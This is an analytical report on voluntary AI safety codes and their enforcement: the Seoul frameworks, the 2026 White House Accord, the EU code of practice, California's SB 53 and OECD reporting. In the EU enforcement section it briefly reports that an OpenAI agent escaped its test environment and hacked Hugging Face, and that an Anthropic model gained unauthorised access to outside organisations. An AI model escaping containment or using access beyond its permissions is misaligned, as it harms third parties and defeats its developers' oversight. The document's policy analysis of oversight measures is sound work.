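| Treatment: safeguards against misuse, theft and loss of control | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding out what could go wrong | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis: how much risk is too much | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest for governance. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail anything like a senior executive in charge of risk. Companies could copy governance arrangements that other industries have used for years, so these omissions are harder to excuse than the weak sections on loss of control, where researchers don't yet know which safeguards work.

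The grades apply only to the documents, and a company might do more or less than its framework promises. But the documents show that a developer that writes its own rules can make them lighter without leaving a code, so it has little need to look for a weaker one. Anthropic and Cohere, for example, both signed in Seoul and published a framework, so they can claim the same status, although one framework scored four times as high as the other.

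### Rules that depend on competitors

Under several of the frameworks, companies judge a model's risk partly by comparing it with what competitors have already released. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

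A reasonable argument for such clauses is that when a dangerous ability is already on sale elsewhere, a company that holds back may lose customers without making anyone much safer. In the race model from the previous section, too, a developer that takes precautions when its rival does not is left with almost nothing.

Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could collectively weaken standards by measuring risk against their competitors' models. Suppose each company regards an increase of less than 10% over the riskiest model on the market as too small to matter. After eight such releases, the newest model could be more than twice as risky as the model that was riskiest at the start, without any company having broken its own rule. A fixed limit on risk would prevent this, but all twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

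Stelling and colleagues found that companies have also weakened their frameworks directly, through revisions that made commitments vaguer or less demanding without a clear justification. Other revisions are harder to judge. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks its framework tracks and said it would handle the subject through other policies. This could be a sensible reorganization or a loosening of the rules. A published list of changes with reasons would help outsiders judge, but Stelling and colleagues note that companies often don't provide one.

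The wording of many frameworks also gives companies discretion. A company "may consider" pausing development, or commits to developing a safeguard later without specifying it. Some flexibility is probably unavoidable when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. But even an auditor with full access would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise only to consider something.

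### Later summits and the Chinese commitments

Britain and South Korea obtained the companies' commitments in Seoul, but the deadline for meeting them fell at a summit hosted by France. The French government wanted it to cover investment and public benefit as well as safety. About sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The organisers didn't ask developers for a new safety pledge comparable to Seoul's.

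India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. This time developers could sign voluntary commitments to share anonymised data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages and settings. These commitments were much lighter on severe risks than Seoul's. They also covered different subjects, so signing them did not replace a company's Seoul promise to publish a framework. But customers and journalists may give a company credit for the newest pledge and forget to ask about the old one.

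The summits had no permanent staff to keep a public list of which companies had published frameworks, write to the eight that hadn't, or ask for an explanation whenever a framework got weaker. Each new host also had its own programme to fill. That left the follow-up to groups such as SaferAI, which can read what companies publish but can't require them to answer questions.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The commitments covered much of the same ground as the White House and Seoul texts, including safety teams, red-teaming, data security and openness about safety practices. They set no deadline for publishing the kind of framework promised in Seoul, but they had the backing of a standing organisation. Chinese developers also face binding domestic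 rules on the AI services they offer the public.

Zhipu had already signed in Seoul, so it didn't use the Chinese code to avoid the international one, but it was not among the twelve companies that had published a framework by late 2025. DeepSeek signed only the Chinese code. A Chinese company has plenty of reasons to join a Chinese industry body besides seeking weaker rules, and the signatures alone don't show which reasons mattered.

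### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and all except xAI had signed the White House commitments of 2023.

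According to reports collected in *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the Accord and circulated the draft. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but didn't sign. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had signed both earlier codes, so shared membership wasn't enough to get them to sign.

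The Accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, including the four layers of oversight that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop models from hacking into other systems.
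2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. There were no deadlines at first, but the White House published some after a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a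 White House statement that the companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The Accord is weaker than the earlier codes in one sense and stronger in another.

| | Text | Checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Eight commitments, from weight security to watermarking | None | None |
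| Seoul, 2024 | A published framework with limits on severe risk | None, but anyone can see whether a framework exists | None |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Controls that the company designs itself | An outside auditor that the company hires | None |

### What the auditors could add

The case for the Accord rests on its third layer, which promises independent assessments. Under the 2023 commitments, outside experts tested models but didn't check whether companies were keeping their word. An auditor who examines a company's controls from the inside could find much that Wang and colleagues couldn't see. The second and fourth layers also deal with governance, where the Seoul frameworks fell furthest below the best existing practice. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) considers outside scrutiny the only way in which the Accord goes further than its predecessor.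 He describes experts embedded in the development process with the power to blow the whistle, but the third layer promises only independent assessments.

Under the Accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls work as the company intended. If a company decides to review one in every thousand of its model's actions, an auditor can give it a clean report for doing so, even if the other 999 needed checking. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, told the BBC that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

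The deadlines make this worse, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, so an auditor that could use that month to push for stricter standards has a reason to go along with what the company wants instead. A similar problem arose in Bova and colleagues' model of private regulators, even when a government was paying.

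The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board, and the four layers don't require anyone to publish them. A board that learns of a serious failure may well act on it, since its members care about lawsuits and the company's reputation. But customers and officials, who decide how much the badge is worth, would not learn of the failure. Publishing even a short summary of each audit would make the third layer much more valuable.

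There is also some doubt about how firmly the companies have committed themselves. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a negotiator who worked for the US foreign investment review committee objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. This is a fair criticism of the main clause, but the text also ends by saying the companies "are committed to doing this". The December deadlines are firmer still, because by January anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor.

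### Whether the Accord displaces stronger law

Critics also worry that a voluntary code gives politicians an excuse not to pass a binding one. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. In June 2026 he signed another order that asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. The final order explicitly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

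The Accord suits this policy. An administration that wants to override state laws needs a substitute to offer, and it can cite a one-page code signed by six leading companies. California can fine developers for violating their own published frameworks, so replacing a law like that with the Accord would remove the penalty without adding another. Developers would then gain much more than the badge from supporting a light code, because it would help them escape a law that applies whether or not they sign the code.

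However, it is hard to blame the Accord for the policy, because the order against state laws came nine months earlier and the administration would probably have opposed those laws anyway. The signatories also wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the law would be easier to write because legislators could see what the audits had missed, and cheaper to obey because the companies would already have auditors and internal teams.

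The 2023 commitments give some support to both sides. The companies promised to follow them only until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges wouldn't be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. The pledges therefore didn't stop the government from issuing binding rules when it wanted them. But Trump rescinded the order after he returned to office, and nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, so the companies were left with promises that carried no penalty.

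## The European Union's code of practice: a voluntary code backed by law

The European Union passed its law first and wrote the voluntary code afterwards. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for every company that places a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, on the European market. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. About three weeks earlier, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a code of practice that describes one way to fulfil them.

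A company that refuses to sign the EU code still has to obey the Act, which makes the Act a *legal backstop* for the code. The company gives up only the easiest way to show that it complies. The Seoul commitments had no such backstop, so a company that didn't join them did not have to produce a safety framework.

### What the three chapters cover

The code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. They help providers meet the duties listed in the European Commission's *Article 53*. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, and have a copyright policy. It must also publish a summary of its training data.

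The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. These developers must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

### What a signature is worth in law

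Lawyers and journalists have sometimes overstated the value of signing. The law firm William Fry told its clients that the Commission would treat a signature as "strong proof of compliance". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The Commission's own text is more cautious. Under Article 53, a developer "may rely" on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard with legal status. Only a company that meets such a standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means the Commission starts by assuming it complies. The European Commission (2025) states explicitly in its guidelines that following the code doesn't create this presumption.

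| | Developer that signs | Developer that doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | The same | The same |
| How it shows compliance | By following the code | By other adequate means, which the Commission assesses |
| What the Commission monitors | Mainly whether it follows the code | The measures it reports, possibly with more requests for information and access |
| Maximum fine | The same | The same |

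Following the code also doesn't guarantee a smaller fine. Under the guidelines, the Commission "may" treat measures that a company has carried out under the code as a reason to reduce a fine. The law, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, requires the Commission to take code commitments into account, but doesn't require a reduction or specify its size.

Until August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. This leniency made little difference, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until then. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so signing commits them less firmly than the law does.

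In the earlier model of a company choosing between codes, a company that signed nothing did no work and got nothing. The law changes that decision because the Act's duties apply whether or not the company signs. Suppose those duties cost 6 to fulfil, and proving compliance costs 1 through the code or 2 in some other way. A law-abiding company then pays 7 if it signs and 8 if it doesn't. It has a reason to refuse only if the code demands work beyond what the Act requires, and that work costs more than 1. If the extra work costs 2, signing costs 9 and refusing is cheaper, not counting any goodwill that the signature earns.

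The main dispute is therefore whether the code goes beyond the law. The European Commission says the code creates no new obligations, but Meta disagrees.

### Who signed, and why

The Commission lists twenty-one companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic praised the code for advancing transparency, safety and accountability. OpenAI described signing as part of its commitment to offering Europeans capable and secure models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

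Others signed despite their objections. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported Google's warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Mistral's chief executive had joined other European business leaders in calling for a two-year pause in the Act a week before the company announced that it would sign. Companies have reason to describe their motives favorably, but the fact that even critics signed suggests that signing had practical benefits. If they had to do most of the work anyway, signing may have been the simpler way to prove they had done it.

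Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and complained that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. Developers had asked to be allowed to sign only some chapters, and many people in the creative industries were wary of the idea, according to PYMNTS. The Commission allowed this, but a company loses the benefit of the code for any chapter it doesn't sign, so xAI must find another way to prove that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

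xAI was choosing its forum, but it wasn't looking for the weakest safety rules. It accepted the chapter with the most demanding safety requirements for advanced developers and rejected the two that apply to every developer. A company facing lawsuits over its training data may well find a copyright promise more burdensome than a promise to test for biological weapons risks, which it might have done anyway.

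Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that Europe was on the wrong path, and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose other five members all signed, so here too shared membership didn't lead companies to the same decision.

### Whether refusal bought Meta lighter duties

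Meta refused to sign the code, but it formally has the same duties as Google and faces the same maximum fine. The Commission also expects companies that don't sign to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a *gap analysis* that compares those measures with the code's. Meta may therefore still have to answer questions about each chapter of the code.

The Act frees open-source developers from some of the paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines also rule out licences that restrict use by companies with more than a certain number of users. Meta has released the weights of many of its Llama models, but Llama's licence has such a restriction, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta.

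Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which gives Meta more time for Llama 4, released in April 2025. But signatories get the same extension for their older models.

Refusing to sign does give a company more room to argue about how to comply. The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, for example, while the code lists particular measures. A signatory that skips one of these has to explain why it isn't following the code it signed. Meta, which refused to sign, can argue that a cheaper measure is adequate, and it saves money if the Commission accepts the argument or if nobody examines it. The value of refusing therefore depends heavily on how well the AI Office checks compliance.

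Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. Meta did not sign, so its competitors help interpret the code without it. The Commission may still compare Meta against the code, which serves as the benchmark for non-signatories too.

### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

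The AI Office has a small staff for this task. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 employees in July, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. But only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a team of this size could follow each of them fairly closely if it largely ignored the rest. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which graded the Seoul frameworks, recommended concentrating on those few companies.

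The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported them on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than thirty companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one.

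Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety and about twenty got questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after its release. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

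The AI Office seems to have chosen the companies mostly by their conduct. It sent the copyright questions to developers that had published no summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. It sent some developers no safety questions because it had already been in close contact with them. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests although they had signed the entire code, so signing doesn't exempt a company from requests.

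The requests to these two companies followed incidents during the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its duties fall on companies that place models on the European market, so it is unclear whether they extend to accidents during a company's internal tests abroad.

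The checks have probably reached companies that didn't sign, too. Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients, and neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu appears on the list of signatories. It is less clear whether the Commission contacted Meta. Euractiv asked Meta and four other developers, and none replied immediately. Meta would be the best test because it is the most prominent company to have refused the code.

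A request for information is also a mild form of checking, because the company writes the answers. If it doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to answer. The Commission can also fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer, but misleading answers are hard to recognise without testing the model. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and rules in force since 10 August set out how developers must give it and its independent experts access. These tests would help most with companies outside the code, because the AI Office knows least about their practices.

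By early December, the only known enforcement was requests, and no fine had been announced. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the AI Office treats informal talks as its first step. Politics could slow enforcement further. After the Commission moved to fine Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". A fine for Meta under the AI Act would probably provoke the same response. If companies come to expect that the Commission won't dare to fine them, the law will strengthen the code much less than its maximum penalty suggests.

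### California's smaller penalty

California put its requirements directly into SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, rather than into a separate code for developers to sign. Developers must publish and follow a safety framework if they train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

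That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company these requirements cover, and a tiny fraction of Google's or Meta's. The EU's maximum penalty is at least fifteen times as large as a share of revenue. A Californian penalty would hurt a company mainly by publicly proving that it had broken its word. None of the voluntary commitments discussed so far led to such an official finding.

The law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a vague promise adds hardly any legal risk compared with a specific one. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must address but lets each company decide how much risk is too much. A higher penalty might therefore lead companies to promise less.

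In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further. This is a reasonable way to satisfy several governments with one text. The drawback is that a state can enforce the promises in the compliance framework but probably not the more ambitious ones in the voluntary policy. The EU code reduces this problem somewhat by specifying more of what a signatory's framework must contain.

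### When one government accepts another's rules

Developers would rather not prove the same thing to several governments. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom and proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU code or something similar, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the one that tests new models.

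Recognition of this kind can save paperwork or lower the standard, depending on who accepts whose rules. Suppose one government requires an internal test that costs 2, and another requires an outside test that costs 6 and would satisfy both governments. Each separate report costs 1.

| Arrangement | Cost of testing | Cost of reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither government accepts the other's rules | 6 | 2 | 8 |
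| Only the lenient government accepts the strict one's rules | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Only the strict government accepts the lenient one's rules | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Each accepts the other's rules | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When only the lenient government recognises the other's rules, the company writes one fewer report but still pays for the outside test. In the last two rows, there is no outside test. Companies would prefer those two arrangements, but they could truthfully describe any of the three changes as a cut in red tape.

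OpenAI's proposal is hard to assign to a row. The EU code is stricter than SB 53 about outside evaluation, which it generally expects for the riskiest models, while SB 53 only requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. But SB 53 is stricter about publication because it requires a public framework, whereas the code has signatories send theirs to the AI Office and publish a summary only if that would help manage risk. If California had accepted the code as a complete substitute, Californians could have lost access to the public framework. A federal testing agreement would have been a worse substitute, because a company can let the government test its models without publishing a framework or promising to follow one.

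Under OpenAI's proposal, signing the code would also have been enough to satisfy California. A signature doesn't create a presumption of conformity in the EU, so it would have counted for more in California than in the EU. A developer could have satisfied California by signing, leaving the Commission to check whether it was following the code.

SB 53 handles recognition more carefully, though only for incident reports. California may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter, which saves developers from filing a duplicate report. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule and then breaks it also violates Californian law, so the state can still penalize the developer.

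Governments can also get a common standard without recognising each other's rules. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's law in many respects but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A developer that wants a single procedure for both states has to use the shorter deadline. This works only while both laws remain in force. If a federal law overrode state rules and set lighter requirements, developers could drop to those across the country.

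### Whether strict rules drive developers away

The usual argument against strict rules is that developers will leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said that the company had no plans to leave, and two years later OpenAI signed the code.

Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to a broader version of this argument, that a country must drop safety rules to stay ahead in AI. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers down a lot, and if the extra speed makes the country safer. On the first point, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the second, he cites research on environmental rules, including a review that found their effects on competitiveness were generally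 small. On the third, he argues that deregulation would make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everyone, including a country's adversaries.

The evidence on competitiveness is the most relevant to whether developers leave, though it comes from other industries. A factory that must filter its smoke can still sell the same product, while a safety test may delay a new model by weeks in a market where rivals release one every few months. The shrinking gap can also support the opposite conclusion, because a government whose developers are barely ahead may be more afraid of slowing them down. Abiri's third point seems stronger because it doesn't depend on how much the rules cost.

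Moving abroad would do little to help a developer avoid the AI Act, because the Act's duties depend on where a company sells a model. They apply to a developer in San Francisco or Beijing as much as to one in Paris. A company can escape them only by keeping the model off the European market and giving up the revenue.

Companies have occasionally withheld products from the EU. In July 2024 Meta announced that it wouldn't release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. Its licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then denied companies based there the rights to such models. Other products arrived late. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months after its wide release elsewhere in 2023, and OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived just under three months after its initial launch. Apple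 brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after their American launch.

These cases show that European rules can keep a product from Europeans, at least for a while. But they are little evidence of the effect of the AI Act's safety rules, which didn't yet apply to general-purpose models when the cases began. Bard was late because of questions from the Irish data protection authority, Meta's main difficulty was also with privacy law, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Most of the products arrived within months, presumably because companies want to sell to the EU's some 450 million people. A small country with equally strict rules would have less reason to expect developers to release their products there eventually.

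## The G7 code and the OECD: one secretariat for several codes

Developers would also have less duplicate paperwork if one organisation collected their reports for several codes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) comes closest to doing this for AI. Its permanent staff runs the reporting for a code of conduct that the G7 countries published in 2023, and works on AI principles, incident reporting and guidance for companies. The AI summits had no permanent staff to follow up on their pledges.

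### The code and its questionnaire

The G7 began work on its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. The code lists eleven actions. Eight of them match the eight White House commitments of 2023 one for one, including red-teaming, guarding model weights and watermarking. The other three are to publish policies for managing risk, to help develop technical standards, and to protect personal data and intellectual property.

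The code is fairly demanding on paper, calling for both internal and independent outside testing for dangers including weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. But it asks developers to take many of the actions only "where appropriate". It also says they should not build systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but doesn't say how to judge which risks are substantial. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it doesn't require each company to set its own limit.

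The G7 also promised tools to monitor whether developers followed the code, and later asked the OECD to design them. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a questionnaire in 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD launched the final version at the Paris summit in February 2025.

The questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk evaluation, security, incident management and labelling AI content. Companies could write as much or as little as they liked, and the OECD published their answers in full. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that many questions only asked whether an organisation did something. For example, companies could answer that they had a privacy policy without explaining how they kept personal details out of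 their training data.

A company may report only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. China meets none of these conditions, so DeepSeek and Zhipu can't report from their home country. The rule also excludes companies based in thirteen countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

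Before publishing a report, the staff checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The staff doesn't check whether the answers are true. The OECD may ask for unpublished supporting information, and it may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate answers or acting in ways that contradict them. Removal is a real but small penalty, and nobody has the job of finding inaccuracies.

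### Who has reported, and who hasn't

The OECD released a simpler version of the questionnaire in May 2026, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI. The table compares the two rounds, using the OECD's public list as of 30 November 2026.

| | First round, 2025 | Version 2.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, probably Google |
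| Based in Japan | 9 | 8 |
| Based in the United States | 7 | 7 |
| Based in France | 0 | 10 |
| Based elsewhere | 9 | 10 |

Sixteen organisations reported in both rounds. They include the leading American developers, Salesforce, the Indian software company Infosys, the Canadian telecoms company Telus, a Korean private school, and six large Japanese companies: Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten. The Canadian developer Cohere joined in the second round. Most of the other newcomers, such as the Paris transport operator RATP, use AI or build products with it.

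Meta, xAI and Mistral have never reported. Meta and Mistral almost certainly knew about the questionnaire, since both helped to shape it, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). In May 2026, Mistral, Amazon and the Japanese technology group SoftBank pledged to complete the new version (OECD, 2026), but none of them had done so by the end of November. More than fifty organisations made this pledge, and the OECD encouraged them to finish by 1 September, but only about twenty had published a report by the end of November.

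Some of the others may be late. But a company could hardly find an easier badge to get, since nobody checks the answers and a careful public relations department could probably write them. Several leading developers still haven't sought it, which suggests it isn't worth much. Only a company's customers and regulators can make it worth more, and many of them may barely know it exists. When Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people who work on AI, about half had heard of the reporting framework but didn't know it in detail.

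Mistral's absence also shows the risk of reading too much into any one list. It signed all of the EU's code of practice, which is much more demanding and is backed by law, so it wasn't avoiding safety commitments in general. A company that already answers to the AI Office may see a voluntary report to the OECD as extra paperwork.

### What the reports contain

In September 2025, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first twenty reports for the OECD. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the main findings. Large technology companies paid more attention to society-wide risks and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which they would add safeguards. Companies that sell to the public often published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly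 disclosed such information in contracts. Few organisations beyond the largest had tried watermarking or similar tools.

Several participants also said that the exercise had helped them internally, because technical, legal and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. This is perhaps the best evidence that reporting changes anything inside a company, but it is self-reported, and participants who found the exercise useless may have been less inclined to tell the OECD so.

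Hersey (2025) pointed out in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that many reporting organisations named European legislation as a guide to their practices. The Hiroshima reports may therefore partly record what companies were already doing to prepare for the AI Act.

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages, and were less impressed. Thirteen reports described company-wide practices, one focused on particular models and ten mixed the two, so readers often couldn't compare them directly. Most companies didn't distinguish what they had done from what they planned to do. They described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show whether it worked.

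Some leading model developers wrote at length about their policies but were vague about how these worked in practice, and others mostly linked to documents on their own websites. Smaller organisations, which had fewer such documents, tended to answer the questions directly.

### What else the OECD does on AI

The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. They are addressed mainly to governments, which make a political commitment to follow them. The G7 built the Hiroshima code on these principles. In 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, so the same staff now supports both groups of governments. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards that draws on news reports.

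The newest addition is *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the OECD (2026) published in February 2026. *Due diligence* is the process by which a company looks for harm it might cause or contribute to and then deals with it. Unlike the Hiroshima code, the guidance also covers companies that supply data, chips or money to AI developers. Two committees oversaw it, one for digital policy and one for investment, so "the same staff" is a slight simplification.

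Unlike the Hiroshima code, this guidance is linked to a complaints process. It applies the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies to AI, and governments that adhere to those guidelines must run contact points that hear complaints against companies. A contact point can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it can't fine anyone.

Of the codes that developers can sign, the OECD runs the reporting for only one, the G7 code. It has no control over the Seoul commitments, the EU code or the White House Accord. The OECD could therefore offer most of the benefits of a shared secretariat only if governments gave it more codes to run.

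### How one staff could change a developer's choice

The most obvious benefit is less duplicate reporting. In the earlier model, a company signed both codes once a single report satisfied both. The Hiroshima code seems well suited to a single report because it overlaps heavily with the White House commitments, and a company could use the same account of its red-teaming for either.

The OECD's due-diligence guidance includes tables that match each step to other rules. For identifying risks, the OECD lists four of the Hiroshima actions, two articles of the EU AI Act and parts of an American risk-management standard, among others. A compliance officer could use the tables to avoid doing the same work twice. But the OECD says that the tables don't establish equivalence, and that a Hiroshima report doesn't count as compliance with any other framework. A developer that files a Hiroshima report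 must still send its documents to the AI Office and publish a framework in California.

For now, the Hiroshima report adds to companies' paperwork, though perhaps not by much. Ema and colleagues interviewed people at eleven reporting companies. Some had mainly reorganised information that was already public, while others had to collect new information from several departments. Some interviewees hoped that national laws would eventually recognise the report, which would give companies a much stronger reason to file it.

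Common definitions could also help customers compare companies. Ema and colleagues noticed that companies used words such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency" with different meanings. If one company counts a test by a sister company as external and another counts only tests by unaffiliated testers, both can truthfully report external testing, and a customer will give them the same credit. A shared definition would let the stricter company show the difference, and following a light code would then earn less credit.

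The OECD is well placed to supply such definitions. The EU based the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely on the OECD's, so the OECD's wording can end up in binding law. The new questionnaire's separate tracks should also make answers easier to compare. Companies are less keen on having their answers scored. When Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking, some objected strongly. According to the OECD's summary, participants said a ranking could punish honesty and discourage others from reporting. This worry is fair while nobody checks the answers, because the most honest company might well get the lowest score, but it becomes a weaker reason to object once somebody checks them.

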